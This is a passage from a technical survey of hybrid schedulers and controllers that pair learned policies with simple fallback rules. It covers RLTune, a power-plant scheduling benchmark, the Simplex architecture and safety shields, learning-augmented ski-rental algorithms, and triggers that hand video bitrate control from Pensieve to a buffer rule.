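The researchers prove that training converges to a point where, to a first approximation, no small change improves the result. That point may be only a local optimum, and they acknowledge that performance may fall when traffic patterns keep changing. In their simulations, the full mixture delivered more data on time than both standard reinforcement learning and versions without the rule, the old networks or both.

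These results appear as learning curves, and the final probabilities aren't reported. Because p2 is the expected fallback rate, training under this design produces that measure as a by-product. Without its final value, we can't tell whether the finished system still uses the rule or needed it only early in training.

A second weakness is that the mixture uses the same probabilities in every state. The queue-length rule does well in light and moderate traffic, so a good trigger would use it then and leave heavy bursts to the network. Zhang and colleagues argue that the algorithm will avoid "catastrophic failure" by raising the rule's probability if the networks fail, but it can do this only as bad results come in. If the new network has a probability of 0.9 and suddenly becomes useless, it will keep making nine out of ten decisions for some time.

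In one of their side experiments, on how much a learner should decide, the network chose users and transmission power directly, without the greedy algorithm. It still did worse than the queue-length rule after 130 rounds of training.

*MARS* (Baheri and Guan, 2020), an older hybrid, scheduled supercomputer workflows, which are sets of dependent tasks, and chose between a rule and a network by the size of the workflow. Baheri and Guan found that a network trained poorly on workflows of fewer than about 512 tasks. MARS merged such a workflow with the next one if it could, and otherwise gave it to a rule such as shortest job first. Larger workflows went to the learned scheduler. In simulation, MARS improved performance by 5% to 60% over other policies, but the learned scheduler alone did better when the settings suited the network. A fixed threshold will sometimes hurt performance in this way,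 because it sends work to the rule even when the network could handle it. Baheri and Guan don't report how much work the rule received.

They also considered padding small workflows with zeros so the network could accept them, but judged this inefficient and ineffective. RLTune, a GPU scheduler from 2025, pads its input this way whenever fewer than 256 jobs are waiting.

### Ranking jobs and setting weights

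In RLTune, Dongare and colleagues pass only the top few jobs in the network's ranking, typically 8 to 16, to the optimizer. The optimizer decides whether to pack them onto few machines or spread them out, within the limits on GPUs, processors and memory, so a poor ranking can delay jobs but can't produce an impossible placement. Only urgent jobs, which can't wait for the network, skip it and go straight to the ordinary scheduler.

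RLTune's results depend heavily on the rule it is compared with. The 70% cut in completion time was measured on job records from a Microsoft cluster, against a rule that ran jobs in order of arrival. On records from Alibaba, RLTune was 1.3% slower than F1, a one-line formula, log10(r) · n + 870 · log10(s), where r is a job's running time, n the resources it requests and s its submission time. Other researchers had found this formula by simulation and regression, so offline computing had already captured what the network could learn about that workload.

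Dongare and colleagues also ran 1,024 jobs on a real cluster with 13 GPUs. RLTune finished them in 24.8% less time than Slurm, a scheduler widely used on supercomputers, and cut the average wait by 30.5%. Slurm ranks jobs by a weighted sum of factors such as age and size, and in this test all the weights were equal. Tuning them might have narrowed the gap.

Asenov and colleagues show how much such tuning can help, though in a different scheduler and only in simulation. Their scheduler first removes the machines that can't run a job, then scores the rest with eight functions. One function favours the emptiest machines, another the fullest, and another those that can fetch the job's data quickly. The scheduler gives the job to the machine with the highest weighted total of these scores.

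For each cluster and workload, the learner gets five tries at the weights. The first is always the default setting. The learner picks the other four in turn, and each try ends with a simulated run of 100 seconds. The system keeps the best of the five, and the reward is

(best score − default score) / (default score)

The default is one of the candidates, so the chosen weights can't score below it in the test runs. The design can therefore fall back to the default weights, but it can't detect weights that do well for 100 seconds and badly afterwards.

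On clusters and workloads like those in training, the learned weights beat the fixed weights by 33% and the best of three standard tuning methods, given the same number of tries, by 20%. On unfamiliar clusters and workloads, the gains were 20% and 6%. These figures imply that a standard method gained about 13% over the fixed weights there (1.20 / 1.06 ≈ 1.13), so most of the improvement came from tuning the rule at all, and less from using reinforcement learning to do it.

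### Would the rule do on its own?

Few papers on hybrids compare the learned scheduler with both a simple rule and the best possible schedule. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, from University College London, does. The task is to decide which of 51 power plants in a model of the Irish grid should run in each of 72 hours. The rule switches plants on in order of average cost at full load, cheapest first, until their capacity reaches m times the demand that wind and solar leave unmet. The margin m is the rule's only parameter. An exact solver computes the best possible schedule.

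The table shows average results on 100 test cases. The second column includes only fuel and start-up costs. The third adds penalties, mainly for unmet demand, and the last shows how often a schedule met practically all demand.

| Scheduler | Cost above optimum | With penalties | Cases with demand met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, m = 1.0 | 1.6% | 24.3% | 19% |
| Rule, m = 1.2 | 7.1% | 10.1% | 66% |
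| Network trained from scratch | 43.5% | 48% | about 90% |
| Network that copies the solver | −0.9% | 253% | 0% |
| The same network after careful fine-tuning | 2.6% | 5.2% | 71% |

The rule's range of 1.6–7% thus leaves out the cost of blackouts. With penalties included, the best margin is the most generous one instead of the tightest, so how good the rule looks depends on the measure chosen. In an extreme case of the same problem, the network that copied the solver was cheaper than the optimum because it left people without power.

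The networks trained from scratch ran about twice as many plants as they needed. At the same level of demand met, their average cost ranged from 6% less to 14% more than that of leaving one fixed set of plants on for all 72 hours. The researchers attribute this to the randomness of training. To explore, the algorithm draws each plant's on-off decision separately, so it regularly switches off a plant that the grid needs. Unmet demand costs $12,533 per megawatt-hour, while a spare plant typically costs $1,000 to $3,000 an hour, so spare plants are worth running while the random switching lasts but wasteful once it stops. To test this explanation, the researchers added random switching while they fine-tuned an economical policy, and its average number of running plants rose from 15.0 to between 17.0 and 19.1.

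The remedy was to start from the solver's schedules and fine-tune in small steps with little randomness. With penalties included, the resulting policy had about half the rule's excess cost (5.2% against 10.1%), which met the standard the researchers think a learned scheduler should meet. But the solver found the optimum in a median of 52 seconds, so an operator who can wait a minute may need neither the network nor the rule. The benchmark's perfect forecasts also favour the solver.

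The researchers then combined the policy with the solver, first by giving the solver the policy's schedule as a starting point (a warm start). Without a warm start, the solver reached its 100-second limit on 42% of cases and ended 2.37% above the best known cost on average. It ended 0.07% above with the fine-tuned policy's schedule and 0.10% above with the rule's schedule. Neither schedule made the solver much faster, and the rule's was good enough for this purpose.

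The result was different when the researchers also used the policy to remove choices from the solver, by fixing a plant as off in any hour when the policy gave it almost no chance of running. With 59% of the decisions fixed, the solver ran 3.8 times faster, and costs rose by 0.10% on average and 1.1% at worst. With 66% fixed, it ran 8.5 times faster, and costs rose by 0.25% on average. When the rule chose which plants to fix, the solver ran 4 to 13 times faster, but costs rose by 2.9% to 4.7% on average and by 26% to 37% in the worst case.

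The network's probabilities show which decisions are uncertain, and the rule provides nothing comparable. But the probabilities are useful only if they are reliable. At a similar speed-up, the network trained only to copy the solver had a worst case of 27.9%, against 4.5% for the fine-tuned network, which had also been trained on the results of its own mistakes.

### What a fair comparison needs

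These results suggest that learned schedulers should be compared with tuned rules. Arrival order and equal weights are easy to beat, but F1 was not, nor was a margin of 1.2 once penalties were counted. The rule should be tuned for the measure that the learned scheduler optimizes, with a similar tuning budget. Asenov and colleagues, for example, gave each method five tries.

The optimum is a useful second reference where a solver can find it, but it has to be the optimum of the same problem. The power-plant benchmark's published solution also uses hydroelectric plants and storage. The best schedule without them costs 9% more, so even a perfect learned policy that can't use them would look 9% worse than optimal. The method used to split the load among the running plants can also shift the reported figure by up to 3.6%. For a large cluster with unpredictable arrivals, nobody can compute the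 optimum in time, so comparing against the tuned rule matters even more.

An evaluation of a hybrid scheduler should also report its fallback rate, which depends on what one counts. Suppose the learned policy makes 98 of 100 decisions, each starting a one-GPU job that runs for an hour, and the rule makes the other two, each starting an eight-GPU job that runs for ten hours. The rule makes only 2% of the decisions but allocates 160 of the 258 GPU-hours, or 62%. A paper that reported only the 2% would make the system look almost entirely learned.

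The fallback rate can also overstate the rule's effect. When nothing in the queue fits, RL-Hybrid switches to a greedy rule that has nothing to start. Those rounds would raise the fallback rate even though the rule changed nothing. It is more useful to count only the rounds in which the rule did something the policy would not have done, and to report light and heavy load separately.

Comparing a hybrid with its policy alone and its rule alone shows whether the handovers were worthwhile. In the Catania system, the policy alone missed 0.2% of hard deadlines. The reference schedule alone would miss none, but it would serve no soft jobs because it contains none. The hybrid beats both. The gap-filling rules, at 50.74% of soft deadlines, are a stronger baseline than the reference schedule alone.

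RLTune and the learned scoring weights have no meaningful fallback rate, because the learner and the conventional part contribute to nearly every decision. The only way to measure what each contributes is to remove one and see how much performance drops. Dongare and colleagues ran a version of RLTune without the optimizer, and the full system improved average slowdown by 52.59% over that version. But the reduced version also lacked the features they had designed for the network's input, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from the optimizer.

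## Proofs about switching between a learned controller and a safe one

The Catania scheduler never misses a hard deadline because its checker accepts a learned plan only if the reference schedule could still finish the remaining work. The argument behind this guarantee comes from control engineering, the study of how to keep machines such as aircraft and motors within their limits. It is older than learned schedulers and works for any untrusted software, including neural networks. In these proofs, a controller is stable if it keeps the system's state within bounds and brings it to a target.

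### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). His Simplex architecture has an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The baseline performs worse but is simple enough to verify. The decision module lets the advanced controller act as long as the baseline could still take over safely. Crenshaw's dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), which Sha supervised, describes the combined system as keeping the baseline's safety while gaining the advanced controller's features.

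*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's paper, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not quicksort, which is fast. The program can run quicksort and pass its output to bubble sort, which needs only one pass to confirm the order if quicksort worked. If quicksort left items out of order, bubble sort corrects them, but this takes longer.

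Sha also argued for keeping the baseline simple because development effort is limited. He assumed that complexity causes bugs, and modelled the probability that a program works as e^(−kC/E), where C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Suppose one team writes a program that works with probability 0.9. If three teams each get a third of that effort, each of their programs works with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. A majority vote among the three is then right about 82% of the time, even if their faults are independent. In this model, voting is more reliable than the single program only when that program is already more than about 95% reliable. Sha concluded that a simple, reliable core helps more than several complex versions.

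The Boeing 777 has this kind of arrangement, with a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's. Sha's group demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a small cart keeps upright by moving back and forth. Users could upload their own control software over the web, even if it had bugs. When the rod's balance got worse, the system took back control before the rod fell.

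### The safe set and the proof

The decision module has to switch to the baseline before the system reaches an operating limit, such as a maximum engine speed, just as a driver has to brake well before a wall. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) works this out for a small vehicle whose baseline brakes as hard as it can. From speed v with maximum deceleration a, the vehicle needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. A vehicle 30 metres from a wall is therefore in this baseline's safe set, while one 24 metres away is outside it, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

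For most systems no such formula exists, and engineers often use a Lyapunov function instead. This function gives every state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at each step while a particular controller is running. A system whose number starts below some value c therefore stays below c and settles at the target. If all states with numbers below c are within the operating limits, those states form a safe set. For the systems Sha considered, this set is an ellipsoid, and standard software can find the largest one that fits inside the limits.

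The proof that Simplex is safe is by induction on time steps. Suppose the state is in the safe set now. The decision module calculates the next state under the advanced controller's proposed action. If that state is in the safe set, the system carries out the action. Otherwise it carries out the baseline's action, which keeps the state in the safe set because engineers chose the set to have this property. The next state is in the safe set either way, so the same reasoning applies to every later step.

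This argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works. Even if the controller were a badly trained network or a random number generator, the system would still stay within its limits, so engineers have to verify only the baseline and the decision module. The proof doesn't cover performance, however, and a system controlled by a random number generator would do nothing useful.

### Checking the state or the proposed action

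A small example shows how much the decision module's check matters. Let x be a system's distance from its target and x' the distance one step later, with

x' = 1.2x + u

where u is the control, which can't exceed 1 in either direction. Without control, the distance grows by 20% at every step. Suppose x must stay between −2 and 2.

The baseline u = −0.7x turns the equation into x' = 0.5x, so the distance from zero halves at every step. The function x² is a Lyapunov function for this baseline because it falls to a quarter of its value at every step. At x = 1.4 the baseline applies a control of −0.98, just within the limit, so the states with |x| up to 1.4 form a safe set.

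A simple decision module uses only the current state, so it has to allow for the learned controller's worst possible action, a full push away from the target. The next state is then certain to be in the safe set only if 1.2|x| + 1 is at most 1.4, which means that |x| is at most 1/3. The learned controller may therefore act in less than a quarter of the safe set. At x = 1, the module excludes it even if it proposes the same action as the baseline.

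A better decision module checks the proposed action and permits any u for which |1.2x + u| is at most 1.4. At x = 1, the learned controller can choose any u from −1 to 0.2. The module allows u = 0.1, which leads to 1.3, and blocks u = 0.5, which leads to 1.7. Checking actions requires a model of what each action does, whereas the state check requires only a bound on how far any action can move the system.

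The blocked action was safe, since a full push of −1 from 1.7 would bring the state back to 1.04. But the formula −0.7x gives −1.19 there, more than the machine can deliver, so the proof doesn't cover that state. A baseline that caps the formula's output at the machine's limit is safe from any |x| up to 2, and with that baseline the module would allow u = 0.5. The learned controller's freedom therefore depends partly on the effort put into designing the baseline. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) design baselines to make the safe region as large as possible and set a deadline by which the baseline must have corrected a dangerous course.

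### Switching back and retraining

According to Phan and colleagues, the traditional Simplex architecture never returns control to the advanced controller once the baseline has taken over. In Crenshaw's description of the pendulum, however, control could return, because the decision module used the complex controller whenever the rod was inside an inner envelope. A permanent switch is safe, but the system loses the learned controller's better performance after a single bad proposal.

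In their Neural Simplex architecture, the decision module can simulate the next several steps with the network in charge and return control to it only if the baseline would not have to step in again. Alternatively, the module can wait until the state is some distance inside the switching boundary. In the example above, it might return control only when |x| is below 0.5. If the baseline takes over at x = 1.3, it reaches 0.65 after one step and 0.325 after two, and the network can resume. The choice between these methods affects only how often control changes hands, not safety, because the module checks every proposal.

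The architecture also retrains the network while the baseline controls the system. The network runs in shadow mode, receiving the real state and proposing actions that the system doesn't carry out. A simulator calculates the state each action would have led to, and the network receives a large penalty if that state is outside the safe set.

Phan and colleagues tested the penalty on a simulated pendulum with two learning algorithms. In one version, the baseline replaced each unsafe proposal and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own unsafe proposal and the penalty. They ran each trained network from 1,000 random starting states, for up to 500 steps each. The networks trained on replacements proposed an unsafe action in all 1,000 runs, after about 15 steps on average, while the networks trained with the penalty never did. This is probably because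 a network that learns only from corrected actions gets no information about its own mistakes. The decision module is still necessary after retraining, because the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% even with no failures in 1,000 runs.

### Shields and unknown dynamics

Reinforcement-learning researchers call a checker that overrides unsafe actions a shield. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) groups such methods by what they do to the action. The table applies their categories to the example at x = 1, where the learned controller proposes u = 0.5.

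| Method | What happens | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | the baseline's action replaces the proposal | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Projection | the shield picks the closest safe action | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Masking | the network can choose only from safe actions | anything from −1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 1.4 |

Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement, projection and masking on a pendulum and a simplified quadrotor. All three kept the systems safe, and replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms. Penalizing the learner each time the shield acted improved training further, which fits the result from Neural Simplex. Projection requires a distance between actions, which they note may not exist when the actions are discrete. A scheduler choosing among waiting jobs has this problem because there is no natural distance between one job and another, but it can still use replacement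 or masking.

A shield that acts only at the last moment lets the learned policy return to the same boundary repeatedly. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this can cause oscillation at the edge of the safe set, and that a robot may get stuck there and never finish its task. Their shield checks several steps ahead. When it finds danger, it simulates the effects of different safe actions, including its own later interventions, and picks the action with the best expected result. In small grid worlds, even a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best path. Like Simplex, the method must start with a safe controller and a way to check actions.

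All these checks need a model of what an action does. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn this model from data. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts the next state with a margin of error, which is wide where data is sparse. Their shield predicts what happens if the learned policy acts once and the backup policy then takes over for up to N steps. It permits the action if, with high enough probability, the system stays within its limits throughout and reaches a set of states where the backup policy can keep it indefinitely. In the example, such a check could permit u = 0.5 at x = 1 if the backup can push with its full force.

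The theorem states that if the check fails at step t with probability at most ε_t, the probability of any violation during the run is at most the sum of all the ε_t. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, each check must hold with a probability of 99.999%, and a run ten times as long needs one-tenth the risk per step. In simulated control tasks, the shielded learner violated no constraints and earned more reward than other safe-learning methods.

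The method reduces the need for a known model but doesn't remove it. Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the designer already has a backup policy and knows the set of states it can keep the system within. Finding that set usually means calculating where the backup can take the system, which requires a model. They also assume a known limit on outside disturbances. The exact prediction over several steps is too hard to calculate, so they approximate it with a normal distribution, and the true risk could differ from the calculated one.

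### Chattering

The proofs so far allow a hybrid to switch controllers at every step, so it can oscillate at its switching boundary. Control engineers call this chattering. Sensor noise often causes it, because noisy readings can fall on alternate sides of the boundary even when the state hardly moves.

de Priester and Sanfelice (2025), in *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, show how it can stop a system from reaching any goal. A point moves along a line, and one policy drives it to −1 while another drives it to +1. A supervisor picks the policy with the higher expected reward, which in the middle of the line is the one whose target is closer. Without noise this works. Now add a measurement error of 0.3 that changes sign every 0.05 seconds. If the point is at −0.1, the supervisor first reads +0.2 and moves it a few hundredths to the right. The next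 reading is too low by 0.3, so the supervisor chooses the other policy and moves the point back. This continues indefinitely, and the point never gets to −1 or +1, although either policy alone would have taken it there.

The remedy is a minimum dwell time, during which the active policy must stay in control. In this example it must be long enough for the point to move more than 0.3 from the centre, where the error can no longer change the choice. From −0.1 that takes roughly half a second, or ten readings. De Priester and Sanfelice's supervisor sets the dwell time by predicting how the state will develop, and switches only if it predicts that another policy will be significantly better. They prove that, under certain conditions, noise below some bound can't cause chattering and the system still settles near its target. Earlier methods with a fixed dwell time had no such guarantee for noisy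 measurements.

Their theorem requires every policy to be safe to follow to the end. Simplex does not meet this requirement, so a timer that kept the learned controller in charge would break its safety proof. At x = 1 in the earlier example, the decision module has to be able to block u = 0.5 immediately, however recently the learned controller took over. A designer can safely apply the dwell time to the baseline alone, so that the baseline must stay in charge for a minimum time before returning control to the learned controller but can take over at any moment.

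### Blending instead of switching

A hard switch can also make learning more difficult. If the network in the example proposes 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 at x = 1, a shield that replaces unsafe actions turns each of them into −0.7, so training gives no indication that 0.3 was closer to being acceptable than 0.9. Penalizing replaced actions helps only in part, because all three proposals receive the same penalty.

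Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, propose a gradual transition. Sha is one of the authors, and the method, AutoSafe, changes his original design considerably. The system always carries out a mixture

(1 − w) · (learned action) + w · (baseline action)

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the state gets riskier. With a proposal of 0.5 and a baseline action of −0.7, a weight of 0.25 gives 0.2, exactly the edge of what is allowed at x = 1. The mixture also reduces random exploration near danger. With w = 0.5, the random variation in the network's actions has half its usual spread. And because each proposal now leads to a different action, the training algorithm gets useful information from all of them.

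The weight in this formula depends on the state, not on the particular proposal. A weight of 0.25 would therefore let an unsafe action through if the network proposed 0.9, which needs a weight of at least 0.44. Cao and colleagues choose the weight so that, given the usual spread of the network's proposals, the probability of an unsafe action stays below a chosen limit. They derive it by treating the safety margin as approximately linear between the two actions. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, unlike that of Simplex, though a hard check can still be applied to the mixed action. In simulated benchmarks, they report safety as strong as that of standard shields and performance equal to or better than that of other safe-learning methods. They also trained the system on a real cart with a pendulum.

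Blending requires that a mixture of two allowed actions is also allowed, as with a motor's force or a network connection's sending rate. A scheduler choosing between starting job A and starting job B can't mix the two, but it could still blend its numerical settings, such as the score weights that Asenov and colleagues tuned.

### The price of insurance

To prove that a learned component can do only limited harm, computer scientists compare the total cost with the lowest cost achievable with full knowledge of the future, rather than showing that the state stays within limits.

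*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, revised from a 2018 conference paper) uses the ski-rental problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for b, without knowing how long the season will last. A skier who knew would pay either b or the number of days, whichever is lower. The classic rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b, which never costs more than twice that amount. If skis cost 10, the skier pays at most 19.

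If a learned model predicts the length of the season, a skier who trusts it completely pays the lowest possible cost whenever it is right. But there is no upper limit on the loss when it is wrong. If the model predicts a five-day season and the season lasts 1,000 days, the skier rents throughout and pays 1,000 instead of 10.

Kumar and colleagues use the prediction to choose the day of purchase. They pick a number λ between 0 and 1. If the model predicts a season of at least b days, the skier buys at the start of day λb, and otherwise at the start of day b/λ, rounding up in each case. They prove that the skier pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost if the prediction is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times that cost even if it is wrong. They call the first bound consistency and the second robustness.

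| λ | Cost ratio if the prediction is right | Cost ratio whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose skis cost 10 to buy and 1 a day to rent. With λ = 0.5, a skier whose model predicts a long season buys on day 5 and pays 14 in total. If the season is long, this is 1.4 times the lowest possible cost. If the season ends on day 5, it is 2.8 times the lowest possible cost, because renting would have cost 5. In general, a skier using λ = 0.5 may pay up to 50% more than necessary even when the model is right, but in return never pays more than three times the lowest possible cost. With λ = 1, the skier follows the classic rule and buys on day 10 whatever the model predicts.

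For predictions that are neither perfect nor useless, Kumar and colleagues prove a bound that rises gradually with the error. At λ = 0.5, the cost is at most 1.5 times the best cost plus twice the error, and never more than 3 times the best cost. They also improve both ratios by choosing the day of purchase at random. For expensive skis and λ = 0.5, the expected cost is at most about 1.27 times the best cost when the prediction is correct and 2.54 times in the worst case.

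The same idea extends to scheduling jobs on one machine when their running times are unknown. All the jobs are there at the start, the scheduler can pause them, and the goal is to minimize the sum of their completion times. Round robin, which gives every job an equal share of the machine, never produces a sum more than twice the smallest possible. With predicted running times, the ratio to the smallest possible sum is at most 1/λ if the predictions are right and 2/(1 − λ) otherwise, where a higher λ means more trust in the predictions. At λ = 0.5 these bounds are 2 and 4, so even correct predictions don't improve on round robin's guarantee. At λ = 0.75 they are 1.33 and 8, so the bound is a third lower than round robin's if the predictions are right and four times as high if they are wrong.

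*Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) describes the ski-rental result as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no algorithm can improve one ratio without worsening the other. The scheduling result is not Pareto-optimal, and researchers have since found an algorithm with the best possible trade-off for two jobs.

### Which premises hold for a cluster

The Simplex proof needs a model of how the system responds to an action, a valid safe set and a baseline that can always keep the system inside it. It also assumes that the software has an accurate reading of the current state and that the baseline acts in time. Crenshaw points out that Simplex could not have kept the pendulum upright if a sensor had failed. One remedy is a margin for error. In one of her examples, a model car must stay half a metre from a wall and its position estimate is accurate to within a quarter of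 a metre, so the complex controller may drive only while the car is at least three quarters of a metre away. For timing, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a system in which a software layer called a hypervisor splits one chip into two isolated domains and limits how much one can slow the other.

The proof may not hold if the model is wrong. Suppose the distance in the earlier example really grows by 60% per step while the decision module assumes 20%. At x = 1 the module still permits u = 0.1, but the state goes to 1.7 instead of 1.3. The baseline then pushes as hard as it can, but the distance keeps growing and five steps later it passes the limit of 2, even though every check worked as designed. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe methods do not apply where no adequate model is available.

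The Catania scheduler meets the premises because its designers know every hard job, its dependencies and its worst-case running time before the system starts. A shared cluster has an exact record of which GPUs are free, which is better information than most machines have, but it lacks most of the other information the premises require.

A scheduler has no reliable model of demand. Kumar and colleagues note that job lengths and future arrivals are generally unknown to the scheduler. It can predict that starting a job will occupy, say, eight GPUs, but not for how many hours. If it can pause jobs and save their progress, it can undo a bad start, with some overhead.

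A safe set for the queue fails for a related reason. Users can submit any amount of work, so no backlog is low enough to be safe. Suppose a cluster of 100 GPUs must keep its backlog to at most 500 GPU-hours of work. If 150 GPU-hours arrive in an hour when the backlog is 480, it rises to at least 530, whatever the scheduler does. A safe set would exist if at most 90 GPU-hours arrived each hour and the jobs always filled every GPU. A greedy rule would then be a good baseline, because it would cut a backlog of 500 to 490 or less within an hour, and a learned scheduler could safely hold back every job for an hour whenever the backlog was 410 or less.

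The greedy rule cannot always recover either. If every job needs 51 GPUs, only one can run at a time, so the cluster does 51 GPU-hours of work per hour. With a steady demand of 90 GPU-hours per hour, the queue grows without limit. Proofs about queues therefore establish weaker, long-run results, as the training-wheels theorem does. Triggers based on uncertainty signals need no safe set, but they lose the Simplex guarantee.

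The ski-rental result needs none of the three premises, and a scheduler can use it to decide how long a job should wait. Suppose a job could start now on scattered GPUs, which would make it run 30 minutes longer, or wait for GPUs in a single machine. Each minute of waiting is like a day's ski rental, and starting on scattered GPUs is like buying skis for the price of 30 days' rental. Under the classic rule, the job waits up to 30 minutes and then takes whatever is free. With λ = 0.5 and a network that predicts when a better placement will appear, the job waits up to an hour if the network predicts one within 30 minutes, and up to 15 minutes otherwise. Its delay is at most 1.5 times the least possible if the prediction is right, and at most three times if it is wrong.

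Dally's timers are similar, but they are based on recent waiting times and carry no such guarantee. RL-Hybrid could limit its null actions this way if it could estimate the slowdown from a poor placement. But the calculation counts only the waiting job's own delay. In the four-GPU example, making the large job wait helps the small jobs a great deal but does nothing for the large job, so this timer would start the large job at once.

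## Experiments on when to hand control to the rule

A shared cluster has no reliable safe set, so a trigger there has to judge from the data alone whether the learned policy still works. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020) ran an early controlled test of such triggers in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define online safety assurance as deciding whether a policy's next decision is reliable, given its training data and everything it has observed since. They tested on video streaming. A randomized trial on live streams had already shown that the learned policy, Pensieve, does badly in conditions unlike its training data, while a simple rule does well on most networks.

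### Pensieve and the buffer-based rule

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of about four seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. Chunks at higher bitrates look sharper but take longer to download. The player keeps downloaded chunks in a buffer, and playback freezes if the buffer runs empty.

Pensieve picks one of six bitrates for each chunk. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) lists the 25 numbers Pensieve takes as input: the last bitrate, the network speed and download time for each of the last eight chunks, the buffer level, the number of chunks left, and six values describing the options for the next chunk. The buffer-based rule uses only the buffer level, picking low bitrates when the buffer is nearly empty and higher ones as it fills. Because the rule isn't trained, it can't face a mismatch between its training data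 and the network it runs on.

Rotman and colleagues scored both with a standard formula:

score = Σ Rₙ − μ · Σ Tₙ − Σ |Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ|

Here Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, Tₙ is how long playback froze while the chunk downloaded, and the last sum penalizes jumps in quality. In the version that Hè and colleagues use for Pensieve, μ is 4.3 and bitrates are in megabits per second, so one second of freezing cancels out a chunk at the top bitrate, 4.3.

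Rotman and colleagues trained Pensieve on each of six sets of network conditions and tested it on all six, which gave six matched pairs of training and test data and 30 mismatched ones. One set was recorded on 3G phones in Norway and another on 4G phones in Belgium. The other four were artificial, with speeds drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

### Three warning signals

Novelty detection compares recent network conditions with the training data. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the training samples and labels anything outside it as novel. Its input is the mean and standard deviation of the last ten network speeds, so it uses no information about what Pensieve does.

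Agent disagreement compares several versions of the policy. Rotman and colleagues trained Pensieve five times, changing only the random numbers at which the networks started. On familiar input the five agents should choose alike, but on unfamiliar input nothing in their training ties their choices together. At each chunk the trigger drops the two agents furthest from the average and computes

U = Σ KL(pᵢ, p̄), where KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a))

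from the remaining three. Here pᵢ holds the probabilities that agent i gives to the bitrates, p̄ is their average, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If two agents give 90% to one bitrate and the third gives 90% to another, U is about 1.0. If all three agree, it is 0.

Value disagreement uses a single Pensieve policy. Pensieve's training also produces a value function, a network that estimates the total future reward from the current state. Rotman and colleagues trained five value functions for the same policy, again dropped the two most extreme estimates, and measured how far the remaining ones were from the average.

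Training the novelty detector took less than eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each agent and four for each value function. Each trigger took at most about four milliseconds per decision, which hardly matters when decisions are seconds apart.

### Smoothing and calibration

Because one odd measurement is a poor reason to hand over control, each trigger looks at the last k observations and switches to the rule only after l alarms in a row. For the novelty detector, l was 3, and k was 5 on the recorded networks and 30 on the artificial ones.

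Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar chunks. Over the test video's 240 chunks, at least one false alarm is practically certain. If the alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row anywhere in the video would be only about 3%. The real chance is higher because successive samples share most of their measurements, so false alarms tend to cluster. Waiting for three alarms also delays the response to real trouble by two chunks, or eight seconds of video. Rotman and colleagues describe no condition for returning control to Pensieve. If the switch is permanent, a run of three false alarms loses Pensieve's advantage for the rest of the video.

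The triggers are hard to compare fairly because their scores have different units, and a trigger that switches too readily will look safe on unfamiliar data simply because it rarely lets Pensieve act. Rotman and colleagues therefore fixed the novelty detector's settings first, then adjusted the thresholds of the other two triggers until all three versions performed equally well on familiar data. Any difference on unfamiliar data then comes from how well each signal detects trouble. The procedure needs only familiar data, which is usually all a designer has before deployment.

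### Results on familiar and unfamiliar networks

Pensieve beat the buffer-based rule in all six matched pairs. The three guarded versions scored between the two, so guarding Pensieve reduced its gain over the rule.

In the mismatched pairs, Pensieve usually lost to the rule and sometimes lost to choosing bitrates at random. Rotman and colleagues rescaled these scores so that random choice gets 0 and the rule gets 1. All three triggers improved Pensieve's worst, mean and median results. Novelty detection had the best worst case and mean, and value disagreement had the best maximum. Agent disagreement did worst overall, with a worst case far below the others and a mean below random choice, although its median was marginally the best.

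Novelty detection hands control to the rule whenever conditions look new, even if Pensieve is performing well. Value disagreement keeps Pensieve running when the five estimates agree, which helps on networks where Pensieve still does well.

Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five agents disagreed even on familiar data because they had learned different strategies that were all good. One agent might hold a steady bitrate, for example, while another follows the network's speed closely. To match the novelty detector's score on familiar data, the calibration had to set the disagreement threshold high enough to tolerate these ordinary differences, which made it miss real trouble. The value functions avoid this problem because all five judge the same policy. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

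Both ensemble triggers would also miss strong disagreement between agents if it stayed constant, because they react to the variance of the disagreement over the last five chunks, not its level.

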